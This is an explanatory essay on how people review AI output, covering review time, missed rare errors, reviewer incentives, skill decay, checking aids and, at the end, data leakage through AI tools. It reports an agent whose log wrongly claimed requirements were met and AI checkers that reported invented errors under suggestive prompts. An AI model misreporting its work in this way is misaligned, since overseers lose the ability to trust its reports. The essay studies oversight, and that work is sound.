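If every output needs review, review time limits how much a better model can speed up the work. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, provides rough figures. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a draft, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft had been perfect, the speedup could not have exceeded 404/113.5, or about 3.6 times. If the expert had to redo every draft not rated better than human work, the speedup would have been only 1.1 times. OpenAI's announcement said that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster, but that figure excludes the time people spend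 reviewing and redoing drafts.

GPT-5 is now an old model, but the upper limit hardly depends on which model writes the draft. A perfect model that responded instantly would raise it only from 3.6 to 3.7. It can rise further only if people review faster or review less. The 109-minute review time comes from GDPval's graders, and someone who only wants to know whether a draft is usable might need less.

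In other studies people saved time by accepting more errors. The consultants whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave an unsuitable task took 37.7 minutes without AI and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Lijo divides the time saved by the extra errors to get a break-even price:

11.5 minutes / 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes per error

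The tool was worth using on this task only if someone could later find and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, by contrast, physicians using GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, and their reasoning scores rose by 6.5 points.

Some studies find that AI slows people down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI. They misjudged the effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Lijo reanalysed the study's 246 tasks and found that total hours rose by 24%. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. In METR's follow-up with late-2025 tools, returning programmers were 18% faster with AI, but there were only nine of them.

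Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI agent systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, likely because some systems make it easier to tell which outputs need attention.

### When review makes the work worse

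Lijo's model leaves out false alarms, in which a reviewer spoils a correct answer. When the language model is accurate, these can outnumber the errors the reviewer fixes. Suppose the language model is right 98% of the time, and a reviewer fixes half of its errors but spoils 2% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the reviewer fixes 10 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils about 20 of the 980 correct ones. That leaves about 30 wrong answers, so accuracy falls from 98% to about 97%. The reviewer would raise accuracy only if they spoiled fewer than about 1% of the correct answers.

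False-alarm rates can be much higher than that. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's scores for teaching videos. They disagreed with 10% of the correct scores and 44% of the planted errors. They caught larger errors more often, from 29% of two-point errors to 55% of four-point errors.

At those rates, experts reviewing 1,000 outputs from a model that is wrong 2% of the time would flag about 9 real errors and 98 correct outputs. If they replaced everything they flagged, accuracy would fall to about 89%. Scoring a video is partly subjective, so false alarms are probably more common than when checking a date or a citation. Still, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists overseer mistakes among the general risks of human oversight.

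### Missing rare errors

The ideal checker reduces effort deliberately, but people also seem to miss rare things when they are trying to find them. The classic evidence comes from visual search, in which participants look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

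Experts at work also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, where half of the cases had cancer.

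The results are worse for extremely rare targets. In a game of spotting illegal items, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An unusual type of model error might be similarly hard to catch, even for a reader who catches the familiar types.

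*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, and so answered "absent" more readily (g = −1.80). Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

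People may also miss errors because their attention drifts. In a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, Dewis, Hout and colleagues attributed most misses to drifting attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). Drifting attention would call for different remedies, such as shorter sessions, than a shift in how much evidence people demand.

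Even so, fewer errors usually mean fewer misses in total. In 1,000 images with 500 targets, a miss rate of 7% leaves 35 targets unfound. With 10 targets, a miss rate of 30% leaves 3. The rise in the miss rate reduces the benefit of a better model, but it would have to be far larger to cancel that benefit.

People need feedback to learn how reliable a model is, yet Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made the shift towards answering "absent" larger, probably because it kept confirming that targets were rare. When people classify items without feedback, some experiments find the opposite shift, with people widening the category to include milder examples as clear ones become rarer. A reviewer who did the same with errors would start correcting sentences that were fine.

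A second reader may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same low rate of targets can develop the same bias, so they tend to miss the same ones.

People who compare each claim in a text with its source are less likely to rely on a vague impression that everything looks normal. Findings about visual search therefore probably apply better to skimming a draft than to verifying it line by line.

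Tests suggest that expectations can change what an AI checker reports, too. In one case from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors in a passage when the prompt gave no hint about the number, and 2 when the prompt suggested there were 2. A human annotator had marked 4. In a different passage, GPT-4o went from reporting 1 error to exactly 6, some of them invented, when the prompt suggested there were 6.

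*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) tested open models that monitored an automated process as its failures became rarer. In results pooled across all prompts, the models appeared to engage less with failures as they became rarer, but the patterns differed depending on how the prompt asked for an explanation. The paper does not assume that any decline in engagement has the same cause as in people.

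### Who has a reason to check?

Lijo's ideal checker counts all the time lost to an escaped error, but an employee may lose only a small part of it. In the worked example, an escaped error takes up 600 minutes. If the employee has to spend only 60 of them, checking is worthwhile for the employee only when the model's error rate is above 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. An employee using a model that is wrong 10% of the time therefore has no reason to check it, and the escape rate is 10% instead of 0.85%.

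Paying people for accuracy becomes less effective as models improve. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* explains that a firm may respond by delaying a better system, using it without oversight and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

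Suppose checking an output takes effort that a worker values at $1 and finds 80% of errors, and the employer pays a bonus for every correct output. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct output by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 to be worth the effort. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be at least $125, and nearly all of that money goes to outputs that would have been correct without checking.

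Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study payment rules that depend only on whether outputs are correct. They prove that if workers are indifferent to risk, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the model's error rate, p, approaches zero. With a fixed bonus for each correct output, this pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p, even if the employer pays the bonus only on outputs it checks at random. For more elaborate rules, such as a bonus for reaching a target level of overall accuracy, the proven minimum grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p.

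Their solution is to plant errors in a small share of the outputs and pay workers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of the outputs contain a planted error, the worker in the example needs a bonus of $25 per correction, which averages $1 per output. These amounts stay the same however good the model becomes. The method works only if workers cannot tell planted errors from the model's own, and someone has to make sure that every planted error is removed afterward. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which might counteract the tendency to miss them when they are rare.

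The proof assumes that workers care only about pay and effort and that nobody can observe their effort. But professionals also have reputations and licences to protect, and an employer can sometimes see whether someone opened the source, so the result applies most directly to paid labelling work and similar piecework.

Many employees have no explicit incentive to check AI output. *The silent threat of AI complacency* (Wright, 2026) summarises six experiments by Le and Kunz with more than 1,300 participants. People were significantly more likely to accept faulty output when it was unclear who was responsible for checking it. Heavy workloads made this worse, as did working in teams whose members assumed someone else would catch the errors. Wright also cites a worldwide survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which two in three respondents said they had relied on AI output without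 evaluating it.

### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers learn to recognise errors partly by doing the work themselves. If a model does most of the work, they get less practice, and by Bainbridge's argument their skill fades just when they need it to catch the rare failures. In Lijo's terms, κ rises, so people take longer to find each error and miss more errors.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) calculates how much of the work people would have to keep doing to maintain their skill. It assumes that they learn only from cases in which the AI fails, and forget when they leave cases to the AI. The minimum share of cases they must work through themselves is

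h = γ/(φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. Suppose learning is ten times as fast as forgetting. If the AI fails 10% of the time, people have to work through half of the cases. At 2% they need 83% of them, and at 0.5%, 95%. For radiology the paper arrives at more than nine cases in ten, which would remove most of the benefit of having the AI.

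These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. According to the paper, if people do learn from checking correct output, the required share still rises as the AI improves, unless such checking teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. But the rise can be tiny. If checking a correct output teaches half as much, the required share in the same example is 15% when the AI fails 10% of the time and 17% when it fails 0.5% of the time, which a department could manage. How much people learn from careful checking therefore matters far more than how reliable the AI is, but the paper's model does not measure that learning.

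*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people regularly do their work without AI, partly so that an organisation always has someone who understands the work well enough to oversee it. Some loss of skill may not matter if a model is so reliable that nobody needs to check it. The difficult period comes before that, when errors are still too serious to ignore but don't happen often enough to keep people in practice.

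### When checking less makes sense

None of this means that people should check everything. In the essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein warns that reliable systems make people careless, but concedes that checking less is often "an efficient response to cognitive cost", because verifying an answer can take longer than generating it.

How much checking is reasonable depends mainly on the stakes. Suppose κ is 5 minutes and repairs take 10. If a missed error takes 30 minutes to put right, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 25%, so someone collecting ideas for a meeting can reasonably use a model that is wrong 10% of the time without checking it. If a missed error takes up 100 hours, as a false citation in court easily might, the threshold falls to 0.08%, and even a model that is wrong 0.5% of the time warrants nine minutes of checking per document. Since the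 same person may reasonably skim some outputs but not others, an overall fall in checking does not by itself show overreliance.

The reasoning holds for each output separately, but better models also lead people to produce more outputs. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) defines the burden on reviewers as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while. If the burden grows by 30% a year, doubling their number postpones the overload by 2.6 years.

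Growing volume can outweigh an improvement in accuracy. Suppose an office produces 1,000 documents a month with a language model that is wrong 2% of the time, and checks them according to Lijo's model. Between eight and nine faulty documents go out a month. The office then switches to a language model that is wrong 0.5% of the time, reasonably stops checking, and produces 3,000 documents a month because they have become so cheap. Although each document is now less likely to be faulty, 15 faulty ones go out a month.

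## What helps people find errors

Aids to checking range from a one-line notice under a chatbot's answer to a formal proof. A useful aid helps people reject wrong output without also making them reject correct output. Avoiding these false alarms becomes more important as models improve. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, an aid that raises the detection rate by 10 percentage points catches two more errors per 1,000 outputs. If it also makes people reject an additional 1% of correct outputs, it adds about ten false alarms.

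A false alarm wastes only a little time if the reader looks the matter up before changing anything. But an aid that makes people doubt everything does not help them find errors, and many trials use overall accuracy as their main result, which cannot distinguish such an aid from one that does help.

### Warnings

ChatGPT carries the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. Students randomly assigned to also see the notice switched in 15.9% of cases, compared with 15.3% for the rest.

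So few students followed the feedback that the notice could hardly have reduced the number further. The result is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds of switching with the notice runs from about half to two and a half times the odds without it. The trial could not measure whether the notice helps people tell good advice from bad, because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses and the feedback was never clearly wrong.

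*The Transparency Trap* (2026) also reports that disclaimers had little effect in a study of 52 mostly young, technically literate people. The study relied on participants' own ratings of trust and did not measure whether they had read the disclaimer.

A general notice applies equally to every answer, so it gives no reason to check one answer rather than another. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University study that used more specific warnings. The researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then had them use it for such tasks. Students warned about summaries checked them significantly more often. The warning about maths had no significant effect, and students still rarely checked answers to those problems. Some students said they already trusted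 AI's mathematical abilities, and some said the time limit had kept them from checking more.

A specific warning can change what people do, but deadlines and existing beliefs can weaken its effect. It also has to be kept up to date, because a warning about a weakness that the developer has since fixed leads people to check the wrong thing. Even sceptical people may miss errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

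### Teaching people where a model fails

Faulty advice misled the Pakistani doctors even though they had taken a general AI course. Narrower training teaches people which tasks a particular model gets wrong. Researchers collect the model's errors on a test, look for groups of similar questions among them, and turn each group into a rule, such as not using the model for linear equations in one variable.

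In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The participants then learned descriptions of the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and repeated the questions. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 got better at predicting where the model would fail. No comparison group repeated the questions without the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

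The lesson also made participants worse at predicting failures on some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, though it rose from 13% to 87% on global facts. Participants seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that the descriptions did not fit.

In an earlier study, Mozannar and colleagues taught people the same descriptions and found that they did not answer more questions correctly when using the model. The two results are compatible, because someone who correctly expects the model to fail may not know the answer either. At work, that person could look up the answer or ask a colleague, so teaching the descriptions might help more there than in a quiz.

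Better models have fewer error patterns that users can be taught to recognise. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school maths problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so teaching users to recognise it would warn them about a smaller share of the errors.

### Explanations

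Many systems show the reasons for an answer or a summary of the steps that led to it. A model can write as fluent an argument for a wrong answer as for a right one, so even an attentive reader may not find the flaw that the reasoning for a wrong answer should, in principle, contain.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on people who could not easily work out the answer themselves. The researchers gave 125 high-school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam and answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 saw different material with the answers.

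| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% |
| The model's full reasoning | 46% | 25% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 49% | 34% |
| Arguments for the answer | 42% | 26% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% |

Arguments for the answer led people to accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. Arguments on both sides led them to accept more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones. Palod and colleagues say no other format did both, but their figures show that the summary did too, by a smaller margin. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance.

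The evidence for "false trust" is also weaker than the title suggests. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer, and lower in every group that saw an explanation. The explanations persuaded people, but more often of correct answers than of wrong ones.

Users' helpfulness ratings would be a poor way to choose between explanations. Participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful most often, 83% of the time. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time, compared with 67% when they did not find the reasoning helpful.

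Experts may benefit more from an explanation because they can test its steps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with a bare diagnosis.

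Spitzer and colleagues' figures suggest that seeing the model's reasoning mainly stopped radiologists from rejecting correct diagnoses, at least compared with seeing the diagnosis alone. Radiologists followed 91% to 94% of correct diagnoses with the reasoning and 81% to 90% without it. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often either way, 30% with the reasoning and 25% to 31% without it. The researchers themselves attribute the gain to doctors' being better able to spot the model's mistakes.

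Some of the gain also came from better advice. The model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Among cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

The list of five diagnoses did the most harm. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. A list of five may look complete, leading doctors to choose from it instead of considering other diagnoses.

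Better models do not seem to write explanations that make their errors easier to catch. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on maths and general knowledge questions, mostly using other AI models as the readers. Each model's score is the readers' average success at judging its answers with the explanation, across four kinds of case defined by whether the answer is right and whether the reader judged it correctly without the explanation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, and they lost most on wrong answers.

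The same thing happened within a single model, Tulu 3.1. On a set of school maths problems, readers who saw its explanations caught 72% of the wrong answers they had previously accepted. After developers trained the model further on examples of preferred answers, readers caught 60%. This training may have made all the explanations more polished, including those for wrong answers.

These results support the worry that the remaining errors are harder to notice, but they aren't conclusive. A better model fails on harder problems, which are also harder to judge. The AI readers agreed only moderately with the 19 students used for comparison. The students, who could do much of the maths themselves, judged 84% of answers correctly without an explanation and 81% with one.

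### Source passages

Readers can check an answer by comparing it with its source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, tested how much of the source people need. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a model's explanation of the answer.

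| Shown with the answer | Time per answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates, so they are approximate. The times cover only answers that people judged correctly.

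The explanation saved 20 seconds per answer but cut the detection rate by nearly half. This drop was not visible in overall accuracy, which was between 81% and 86% in all three groups, with no statistically significant differences. People with the explanation were just as confident as the others.

The paragraphs saved time and led people to reject more answers, both wrong and correct. When a paragraph does not contain the fact, a reader cannot tell whether the answer is wrong or the evidence is elsewhere in the article, and some readers apparently assumed the answer was wrong. The problem was greater for lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article. For short facts such as a location, the kind of supporting material made no significant difference to accuracy.

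The software could also mislead people because it ranked paragraphs by the words they shared with the answer, so a wrong answer affected which paragraphs people saw as evidence. In the experiment, people who saw the paragraphs could not open the article. A tool in real use could link each paragraph to its place in the document, so that a reader in doubt could read on instead of guessing.

Blanchard and colleagues also conclude from their review that citations and visible inconsistencies reduce reliance on wrong answers more dependably than explanations do. They suggest that a source makes checking easier, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it any easier to check. In Lijo's model, easier checking lowers the escape rate, though a source helps only if someone reads it.

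### Confidence signals

People can use a confidence signal to decide which answers to check. The simplest signal is a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but". Zhu and colleagues had a model reword its least confident answers so that they sounded unsure. This hardly helped readers find the errors, and rewording every answer worked at least as well. Model confidence was too poor a guide to which answers were wrong.

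In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their 2025 trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used other models to rate ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. A randomly chosen group also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests and saw a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average from three models of different families, and a red light meant low confidence.

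Physicians with the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three faulty recommendations, they scored about 15 points higher on those cases. The average does not show whether physicians also rejected more good advice, but any loss from doing so was smaller than the gain from catching errors. Half of the recommendations were faulty, so the signal had far more errors to flag than it would with a good model. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either might account for the result.

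A hypothetical example shows how a good signal could help when errors are rare. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time, and the light turns red for 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of correct ones. Of 1,000 drafts, 114 get a red light, and 16 of these (14%) are wrong. Of the 886 with a green light, 4 (0.45%) are wrong. Using the figures in Lijo's example, where checking is worthwhile above an error rate of 0.85%, a reader should spend 14 minutes on each red draft and leave the green ones unchecked. This takes an average of 1.6 minutes per draft instead of 4.3, and the escape rate falls from 0.85% to 0.5%.

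The benefit depends on how accurate the signal is. If the light turned red for only half of the wrong drafts, 1.1% of the green ones would be wrong. Readers would then need to check the green drafts too, but those who had come to rely on the green light might not do so.

### A first answer of one's own

Some designs make people think before they can use the AI's answer, either by imposing a delay or by asking for their own answer first. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such "cognitive forcing functions" on decisions about nutrition. People followed fewer wrong suggestions, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary of this and later work, such measures reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance, which suggests that people also reject more good advice.

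Giving an answer before seeing the AI's response protects people from its errors only some of the time. In the trial of ChatGPT's notice, the medical students all chose a diagnosis before they saw the feedback, and they changed only about 15% of their answers. Scientific American describes a simulation of drone warfare in which people classified images as civilians or enemy combatants, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Their first judgements were mostly accurate, but they reversed them in most cases where the robot disagreed.

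When forming their own answer first does protect people from a model's errors, it can also make them less receptive to its good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software's suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but made little difference to those who had. This is a serious drawback if the model is usually right.

Doing the task before seeing the model's answer is also practical only for short judgements, because of the time it takes. In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts took nearly four times as long to do a task as to assess a draft, so doing the task first would take far longer than the review it was meant to improve. A doctor can write down a likely diagnosis in a few seconds, but writing a legal brief just to compare it with the model's would take too long.

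A milder approach is to show people the evidence before the model's answer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) compared the two orders in a study of 552 American adults who judged health claims. In a short test with the assistant's help, people who saw the answer first misjudged about 11% of claims, and those who saw the evidence first misjudged about 8%. The assistant was always right, so every misjudgment went against a correct answer, and the study cannot show whether either order helps people catch errors.

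### Displays of an agent's steps

An AI agent that searches websites or fills in forms may take dozens of steps, and an error in any one can spoil the result. Most agents show a log of what they did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use these logs, each with 12 technology workers. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser.

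One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared shorter displays. People recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan without showing the step that the agent carried out badly.

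For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list. The display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant screenshot. When people correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary log. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%.

The published averages imply that the new display did not improve error detection, since participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either display. The small gain in accuracy came from correct results, of which they rejected two with the ordinary log and none with the new display. With the new display, they were also more confident when they missed an error, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The green ticks may have contributed to this, because they repeated the agent's own account from the log,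 even when it wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement.

Participants valued the list of the agent's assumptions, such as whether the family lived in Washington State. A log normally records what an agent did, but some of the most useful information was about what the agent had not found or had decided without asking.

### Checks by a second model

A second model can review every output without getting tired. Its weakness is that it may make the same mistakes. Let b be the share of the first model's errors that the second model shares and therefore approves, and d the share of the other errors that it catches. If somebody repairs every error it catches, then

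escape rate = q(b + (1 − b)(1 − d))

Suppose one model gets 5% of answers wrong, and a second model reviews them and catches 90% of the errors it does not share. If the models share no errors, errors remain undetected in 0.5% of answers. If the second model shares half of the first model's errors, the figure is 2.75%, and adding more reviewers that share the same errors cannot bring it below 2.5%.

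Comparing several answers from the same model can help people find errors, but how well it works depends on the type of error. Zhu and colleagues had a model compare each answer with other attempts at the same question and rewrite the explanation to point out disagreements. On maths problems, this helped readers in all six comparisons, raising their scores by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, it did not consistently help, and in one case the score fell by 0.07. A model's calculation errors may well differ between attempts, but it is likely to repeat a false fact it has learned.

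When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim in factual answers and marked the doubtful ones, readers' scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09. But the answers came from three much smaller models, so the result gives little idea of what happens when the two models are about equally good. People who already use the best available model have no stronger one to check its answers.

The errors in the traffic-light trial were also unusually easy for other models to catch. The researchers had planted them in ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was little reason to expect the three rating models to share them. If the mistakes had been ChatGPT's own, the light might have been green more often. None of these studies measured how often models from different companies make the same mistake, which is needed to estimate b.

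The second model's instructions also matter. Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer, but the same model had written both the answers and the explanations, and it was instructed to justify the answer. People who saw these explanations rated their trust in the original system at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who had the full article. Instructing a model to challenge the answer can work better. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a case study of AI-assisted research in economic theory, an adversarial check exposed three false claims. The paper presents this as a demonstration and does not estimate how often such checks succeed.

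A second model is most useful when it can open the source, as the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment could. A model that answers from memory does not verify the output, even if it comes from another company.

### Tests, calculations and proofs

People can check some output with a procedure that requires no judgement. Cook's *Automation and Validation* describes several such procedures, including consistency checks. A consistency check tests a condition that correct output must meet, such as the two sides of a set of accounts being equal. Output that fails the check is wrong, but output that passes may still contain errors.

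A certificate is extra information that makes a result easy to confirm. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given the answer 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The certificate works equally well whether it came from a person, a reliable model or an unreliable one.

Formal proof lets people check much harder claims. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean or Rocq, and a program checks every step. Writing such proofs by hand is slow and expensive, but an AI system can now supply one with its result. The checker will reject a faulty proof unless the proof exploits an unknown bug in the checker, whose core is small and heavily tested.

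Cook thinks it is much more likely that people will prove the wrong thing. He once examined formally verified collision-avoidance software for Amazon's drone programme and found that, although the proof was valid, it rested on unrealistic assumptions, such as two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

Tests of ordinary software have the same limitation. Suppose a programmer asks for code to sort a list, then tests only whether the result is in order. Code that returns an empty list passes every time. A test that the result contains the same items as the original would expose the fault, but somebody has to think of it. The overseers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed the hidden defect for the same reason.

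Mechanical checks catch nearly every error and reject almost nothing correct when people have correctly specified what to check. Their accuracy also does not drop when errors are rare. However, they cannot fully check much professional writing. Software can check whether a court judgment exists and contains a quotation word for word, but deciding whether the judgment supports the argument requires interpretation.

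### Which aids improve both rates?

Few aids have clearly helped people catch more wrong output without also making them reject more correct output. Mechanical checks do this where they apply. Among aids to human judgement, the best evidence is for combining pay with immediate feedback, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but few workplaces could copy that. Showing people arguments for and against an answer also helped them catch more wrong answers and reject fewer correct ones, but the study was too small to rely on.

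The traffic light is promising because it improved doctors' overall scores, but it is still uncertain how it affects their responses to good advice and to errors that a model makes naturally. Source paragraphs helped people catch somewhat more errors but also led them to reject more correct answers. People given the full article raised fewer false alarms but took longer. Step-by-step reasoning reduced false alarms among radiologists, and the new agent display may have done the same for technology workers, but neither group caught a larger share of errors. General warnings have shown no reliable benefit, and one-sided explanations can make people worse at detecting errors.

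A reader checking a long report could combine the more promising aids. Software could first recalculate the totals and confirm that the cited documents exist. Models from different companies could then flag doubtful claims. The reader could open the source for each flagged claim and for a random sample of the rest, and use the sample to estimate how many errors the flags miss, including those that all the models share.

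## How confidential data leaks through AI tools

Using a language model can leak confidential data even when its answer is accurate. Suppose a manager pastes a confidential settlement agreement into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The agreement includes a former employee's name, her medical condition and the amount the company paid her. The disclosure happens when the text reaches the provider's servers, before the model writes the summary, so checking the summary cannot undo it.

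Data leakage occurs when using an AI tool exposes confidential information to people or systems that should not have it. If a manager sends a confidential agreement to an AI tool, whether this is a leak depends on who may see the agreement and on what terms the provider holds it. Sending it may be no worse than storing it with an email service if the company has a suitable contract with the provider, but doing so from a personal account may breach the agreement's confidentiality clause.

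### Storage, human review and training

Providers normally store conversations, partly so that users can return to them and partly to investigate abuse. While a conversation is stored, the provider's staff or contractors might read it, a hacker might steal it, or a court might order the provider to hand it over. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

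The provider may also use the agreement to train later models. King and colleagues read the privacy policies of six American developers in 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and that some kept the chats indefinitely. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promised not to train on business customers' data by default.

How long a provider keeps chats can also depend on whether the user allows training. Under consumer terms that Anthropic announced in August 2025, it could keep chats for up to five years if the user allowed training, and for 30 days if the user refused. Providers often revise such terms, so the relevant version is the one in force when the manager sent the agreement. Opting out stops future training, but it doesn't remove the text from a model already trained on it, and the provider may still store the chat.

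### Memorised text and shared links

A model trained on a document can sometimes reproduce parts of it word for word. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some of the text they recovered appeared in only one training document. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated many times in their training data, so a settlement agreement that appears once is at much lower risk than a widely copied news article.

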